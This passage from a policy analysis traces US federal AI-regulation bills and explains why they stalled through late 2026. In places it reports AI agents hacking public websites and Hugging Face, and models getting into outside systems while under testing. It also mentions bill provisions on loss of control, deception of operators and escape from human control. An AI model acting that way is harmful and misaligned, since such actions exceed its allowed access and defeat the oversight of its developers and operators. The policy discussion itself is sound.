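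Foreign developers also complicate licensing. Altman warned in 2023 that regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster. In the August 2026 letter, Warner's office made a similar point about Chinese models that look cheaper and more predictable to customers. An American licensing requirement could keep a foreign company from selling in the United States, but it would do little about weights the company had already put online.

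Blumenthal said at the May hearing that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules partly address Hawley's worry about industry control of the regulator, but they do not provide the staff it would need.

In 2023 critics could also object that there were no agreed tests on which to base a licence. That objection is somewhat weaker now that government institutes and private organisations test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Two of the five witnesses at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 led organisations that do this work, Model Evaluation and Threat Research and Apollo Research, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported in June that another proposal in Congress would make large frontier developers hire auditors licensed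 through the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, so its sponsors apparently expect enough qualified auditors to exist.

But a test can reveal a dangerous ability more easily than it can show that a model has none, and there is still no agreed test result at which regulators should refuse a release. In a June critique of a blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depended on "unstated prerequisites". A licensing law written now could require good tests with more confidence than in 2023, but it would have the same problem because someone would still have to choose the passing result.

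### The bill of 2025

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. The bill drops the framework's provisions on lawsuits, Section 230, exports, public disclosure and consumer protection.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so GPT-4, the framework's own example, would probably fall outside the bill. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. That process would be slow, and the threshold may have to come down as training becomes more efficient, as Altman said in 2023.

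A covered developer would have to "participate in the program" and hand over what the department requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, whether by selling access or publishing the weights. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The department would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the model's operators, and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Expert teams would attack the model's safeguards as a skilled criminal might. Where feasible, outsiders would also assess the model, and some evaluations would be blind. The developer would get a report on the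 risks. The bill provides for classified testing and does not require the department to publish results.

Some of these definitions are very broad. "Loss of control" includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, so an ordinary software bug could count. This matters little while the department is only collecting data, but if loss of control were a ground for refusing a licence, the department could refuse almost any model.

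Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and then update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would also develop options for the government, including possible nationalisation, in case AI seemed likely to become able to match or exceed people at most tasks and escape their control. Congress would not have to adopt any of this. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

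### How close the bill comes to a licence

Published descriptions of S. 2938 differ on what it would require. The press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), described a duty to submit product information before deployment. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, described a duty to submit systems for testing. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that models would need "testing and approval".

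S. 2938 has no approval step. A developer complies by taking part in the testing and answering the department's requests, whatever the tests find. If the tests showed that a model could help build a biological weapon, the department would report the danger and could recommend safeguards, but the bill would not stop the developer from releasing the model. The 2026 Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft would give the government the power to block a release, as Stan reported.

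The bill's effect on releases depends largely on the word "participate", which it does not define. If participating means enrolling and answering questions, a developer could release its model before the department had finished testing it. But a department short of testers could delay a release for months without refusing it if developers must complete the tests. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, and it provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out. That review, from a blog on security regulation, concluded that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight power but still creates "a de facto regulatory scheme".

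S. 2938 would give the government the information a licensing body needs, and enough leverage to get it, but not the power to refuse approval. Gathering evidence first seems reasonable, given how little agreement there is on what standard AI systems should have to meet. But for at least a year, the public would have only the protection that developers chose to provide after reading the department's reports.

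### The two examples

The framework probably covers the résumé tool, although it does not mention hiring. At the May hearing, Blumenthal said that some uses of AI might need to be restricted or even banned, including decisions that affect people's livelihoods. If so, the vendor would need a licence because it develops a model for a high-risk situation. The retailer would not need one, but it would have to tell applicants about the software and let them ask for a human review. Applicants could sue if the tool violated their civil rights. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would not give applicants a right to human review or a right to sue.

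Under S. 2938 the vendor and the retailer would normally have no obligations, since a résumé-screening tool needs far fewer than 10^26 operations. But the bill treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer. If the vendor heavily retrained a very large open model to score résumés, it might have to join a programme designed to look for weapons risks and loss of control. The programme does not specifically test whether a tool treats applicants fairly.

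A frontier developer would need a licence under the framework and would also face lawsuits, export limits and disclosure duties. Under S. 2938, it would have to take part in testing and might have to give the Department of Energy its model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

Neither proposal deals clearly with harm that a model does before release. The framework calls for testing before deployment but doesn't say how a developer should keep those tests safe. In S. 2938, a developer "deploys" a model only when it gives access to someone outside the company, so the ban on release would not restrict the developer's own use. The department could ask for information about an unreleased model, because the bill's duties can begin when a developer starts a training run, but it could not order the developer to stop using the model. Rozen reported that several models got into outside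 systems in 2026 while their developers were testing them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the September 2026 hearing that Congress should require evaluations during development and internal use. In the letter ARI published that month, the coalition also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally.

### The request for a vote

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley had also opened an investigation into a reported attack by hundreds of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face,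 a platform for sharing AI models (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*).

Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill at the hearing on September 30. Hawley, who chaired it, spent more time on a new plan similar to the one he had put to Altman in 2023. He said he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to confirm that criminal hacking laws apply to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that prosecutors might struggle to use those laws, which often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Ohm recommended strict liability for developers, so a victim would not have to prove that the company had been careless.

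## Why has none of them passed?

No committee has voted on any version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The Thune-Klobuchar bill, S. 3312, went furthest. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, 2024, but did not formally report it until December 18, and it expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal never turned their 2023 licensing framework into a bill. They introduced S. 2938 instead, which has had no vote.

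Only about 2% of the bills introduced in a recent Congress become law under their own number, although parts of others pass inside larger bills. A single bill's failure in one Congress therefore needs little explanation. It is harder to explain why seven years of attempts have produced no law of this kind, even though some of the bills had sponsors from both parties and one came from John Thune, now the Senate majority leader.

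### Sponsors, the calendar and the 60-vote rule

Of the three proposals, only the Algorithmic Accountability Act lacked Republican sponsors. Without Republicans, it could not have reached 60 votes in the Senate. But this does not explain why the bill never left committee in the House, where Democrats held the majority from 2019 to 2022 and could have reported it with their own votes.

In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee instead worked on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan privacy bill that would have required large data companies to assess their algorithms for harm and send the results to the FTC. The committee approved it 53 to 2, so most of its Republicans accepted a form of impact assessment in a bill that also would have set a single national privacy standard. The bill never reached the House floor, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians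 objected that it would override their state's stronger law.

S. 3312 had sponsors from both parties, and its main problem in 2024 was time, since the committee took nearly five months to report the bill after approving it. But lack of time doesn't explain why Thune still hadn't reintroduced it by September 2026, after becoming majority leader in January 2025 with more control than anyone over what the Senate votes on. Lack of time also doesn't explain why S. 2938 and the Algorithmic Accountability Act haven't passed. Sponsors introduced S. 2938 with 15 months left in the Congress, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act had most of a Congress ahead of it in 2019 and in 2025.

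None of the three has reached the Senate floor, so the 60-vote rule has not directly stopped any of them. Leaders may well have declined to give floor time to bills they expected to fall short of 60 votes, but that is an inference from how the Senate usually works.

### The forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, chose to educate senators before asking them to vote. He held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and advocates between September and December 2023. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that urged at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI and left regulation to the committees.

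This explanation fits the licensing framework best. Hawley and Blumenthal published it five days before the first forum, and the roadmap did not adopt a licence. The forums probably delayed S. 3312 too, but the roadmap's reliance on committees did not prevent the Commerce Committee from approving the bill two months after the roadmap came out. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had already failed twice before the forums began.

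### Lobbying and China

Companies lobbied more as Congress took up AI. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. But disclosure forms list the bills and subjects a company discussed, not its position on them, so the totals cannot show that industry blocked a particular bill.

Companies' public positions also differ. OpenAI's chief executive called for licensing in 2023 and Microsoft praised the framework, while IBM preferred rules for particular uses. A company can support a principle in a hearing and fight the details in private, and Anthropic's objection to an injunction power in the 2026 draft shows how important one clause can be. Lobbying is a plausible reason why sponsors struggled to settle such clauses, but it is a weak explanation for the failure of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which never got far enough for the details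 to matter.

The argument about China applies mainly to frontier models, since a retailer that tests its résumé tool for bias does not slow frontier research. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). None of the three proposals is a moratorium, although a slow licensing body could have a similar effect. Hawley and Blumenthal saw competition with China as a reason to legislate, since their framework included export controls.

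### The change of administration

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration has since resisted binding rules. When a draft House bill on AI appeared in June 2026, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

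That is a strong explanation for 2025 and 2026. Republican leaders have little reason to force a vote on a bill their own president might veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. But S. 3312 had expired 17 days before Trump took office, and two of the four versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act failed under President Biden. Hawley also does not present S. 2938 as a challenge to the administration. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

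### The dispute over state laws

Preemption had little to do with the failure of the Algorithmic Accountability Act or S. 3312, since neither set out to override state laws. But the dispute over it has shaped nearly every attempt since 2025 to pass a broad federal AI law. Companies want one set of rules and are more willing to accept federal duties if state duties disappear. Many Democrats and some Republicans will give up state laws only for a federal standard that is at least as strong.

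In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws without putting a federal standard in their place. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a tax and spending bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, because Cruz voted for removal just after his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had collapsed.

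Trump then acted alone by signing an executive order in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the main decision remained with Congress and the courts.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to trade preemption of state laws for new federal duties. Their June 2026 discussion draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use the models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA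 Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as S. 2938, and adds duties as the developer's revenue and AI spending rise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
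|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

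The bill thus combines the tiers of S. 3312 with licensing, but it licenses verifiers rather than developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer could challenge the order at a hearing where the government would have to justify it. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, which would address some of the senators' complaints about the administration's case-by-case restrictions.

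The résumé tool would fall outside the bill, and state and city hiring laws would remain in force. The preemption clause covers new state requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, such as those in recent California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's summary mentions no time limit on this clause, although Roll Call still described a three-year limit in September.

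Supporters see the preemption clause as a fair exchange. In a release from Representative Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised uniform standards over a patchwork of fifty state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Much depends on whether Congress would strengthen the federal rules later, since states could no longer fill the gaps. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

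### Colorado, where a broad law did pass

Colorado enacted a law in May 2024 that resembles both the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the lower tier of S. 3312. It covers "high-risk" systems that help make consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. A vendor must take reasonable care to prevent its résumé-screening tool from discriminating. A retailer that uses the tool to hire must do the same, assess the tool every year, notify applicants and, where feasible, let rejected applicants appeal to a person. The state attorney general enforces the law.

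Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with stated reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025 and again at a special session that August, where they instead postponed the start to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, 19 months after Polis signed the law and before it had taken effect, Trump issued an order that singled it out as an example of harmful state regulation.

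Nobody had yet carried out a yearly assessment under the law, so the delays don't show whether these assessments reduce discrimination. They do suggest that a broad AI law needs continued support after it passes. Legislators agreed on a general duty of care in 2024 but then could not agree on whether the vendor or the business using the tool should bear its costs. The federal bills would leave many such questions to an agency, so companies could reopen the argument when the agency writes its rules.

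### A narrow law that passed

Congress has regulated one harmful use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19.

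Hawley and Blumenthal's framework had also called for a ban on fake sexual images, so one small part of it became law in another form. The Act addresses a single, easily described harm with identifiable victims. Two existing agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, enforce it, and Congress did not have to decide which AI systems are dangerous.

Many narrow AI bills have failed, so narrow scope does not by itself explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. The Act also had unusual help from First Lady Melania Trump, who campaigned for it, and it still needed a second attempt after an earlier version passed the Senate in December 2024 and died in the House.

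### The Senate talks of 2026

By September 2026 the successor to S. 3312 looked like the Senate's best chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterm elections. Cantwell, who had chaired the Commerce Committee when it approved S. 3312, was not part of the negotiations, and on September 9 she raised her concerns publicly. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the bill the most likely route to action that year but expected it to face difficulties.

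On September 14, Thune said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but he urged a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The same day Trump, who called the fears about AI a "hoax", posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 15, Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

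Cantwell told the Senate that day she wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. She had already said she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, told reporters he did not see a solution that would get a vote, citing the short time left and other priorities. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as calling an AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them.

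On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said they did not yet have a bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). None of the negotiators publicly blamed Trump. His opposition probably made Republicans less willing to compromise, but Cantwell's objections and the calendar would have been obstacles under any president.

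Democrats were also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation. The growing number of bills made agreement harder. Besides the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938, members could support a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Roll Call found in mid-September that no bill had a critical mass of support.

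Cantwell published her alternative, a six-point framework, on October 7. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, would set standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents. The framework also addresses the use of AI in "consequential decisions", which the Algorithmic Accountability Act covers and the Senate draft does not. It has no legislative text, and an aide told Roll Call that the penalties would emerge in later discussions (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

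### After the election

On November 3 Minnesotans elected Klobuchar governor, so the Senate talks will lose their lead Democrat in January. The same elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Thune will no longer control the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, a post Cantwell could take back. The Senate bill does not appear to have had a markup by early December.

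AI became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan" on AI that would support outside evaluation and hold companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI and asked them to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successors without human control. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers.

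Schumer was reelected Democratic leader on December 1 (MPR News, *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader*, 2026). His spokesperson had told Giella (*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026) that Democrats would make AI a top priority and were preparing comprehensive legislation to "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson did not say which bill they would start from. In the House, the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has called for slower AI development and has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause remains unpopular with some Democrats.

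The new majority removes one obstacle, because Democrats can now schedule markups and votes without Republican consent. Hickenlooper said they would likely hold up to 56 Senate seats, which would leave them at least four votes short of ending debate. They would also need Trump's signature, or enough Republicans to override a veto. Preemption is the obvious concession to offer in return, but Cantwell has said she would oppose it without a strong federal standard.
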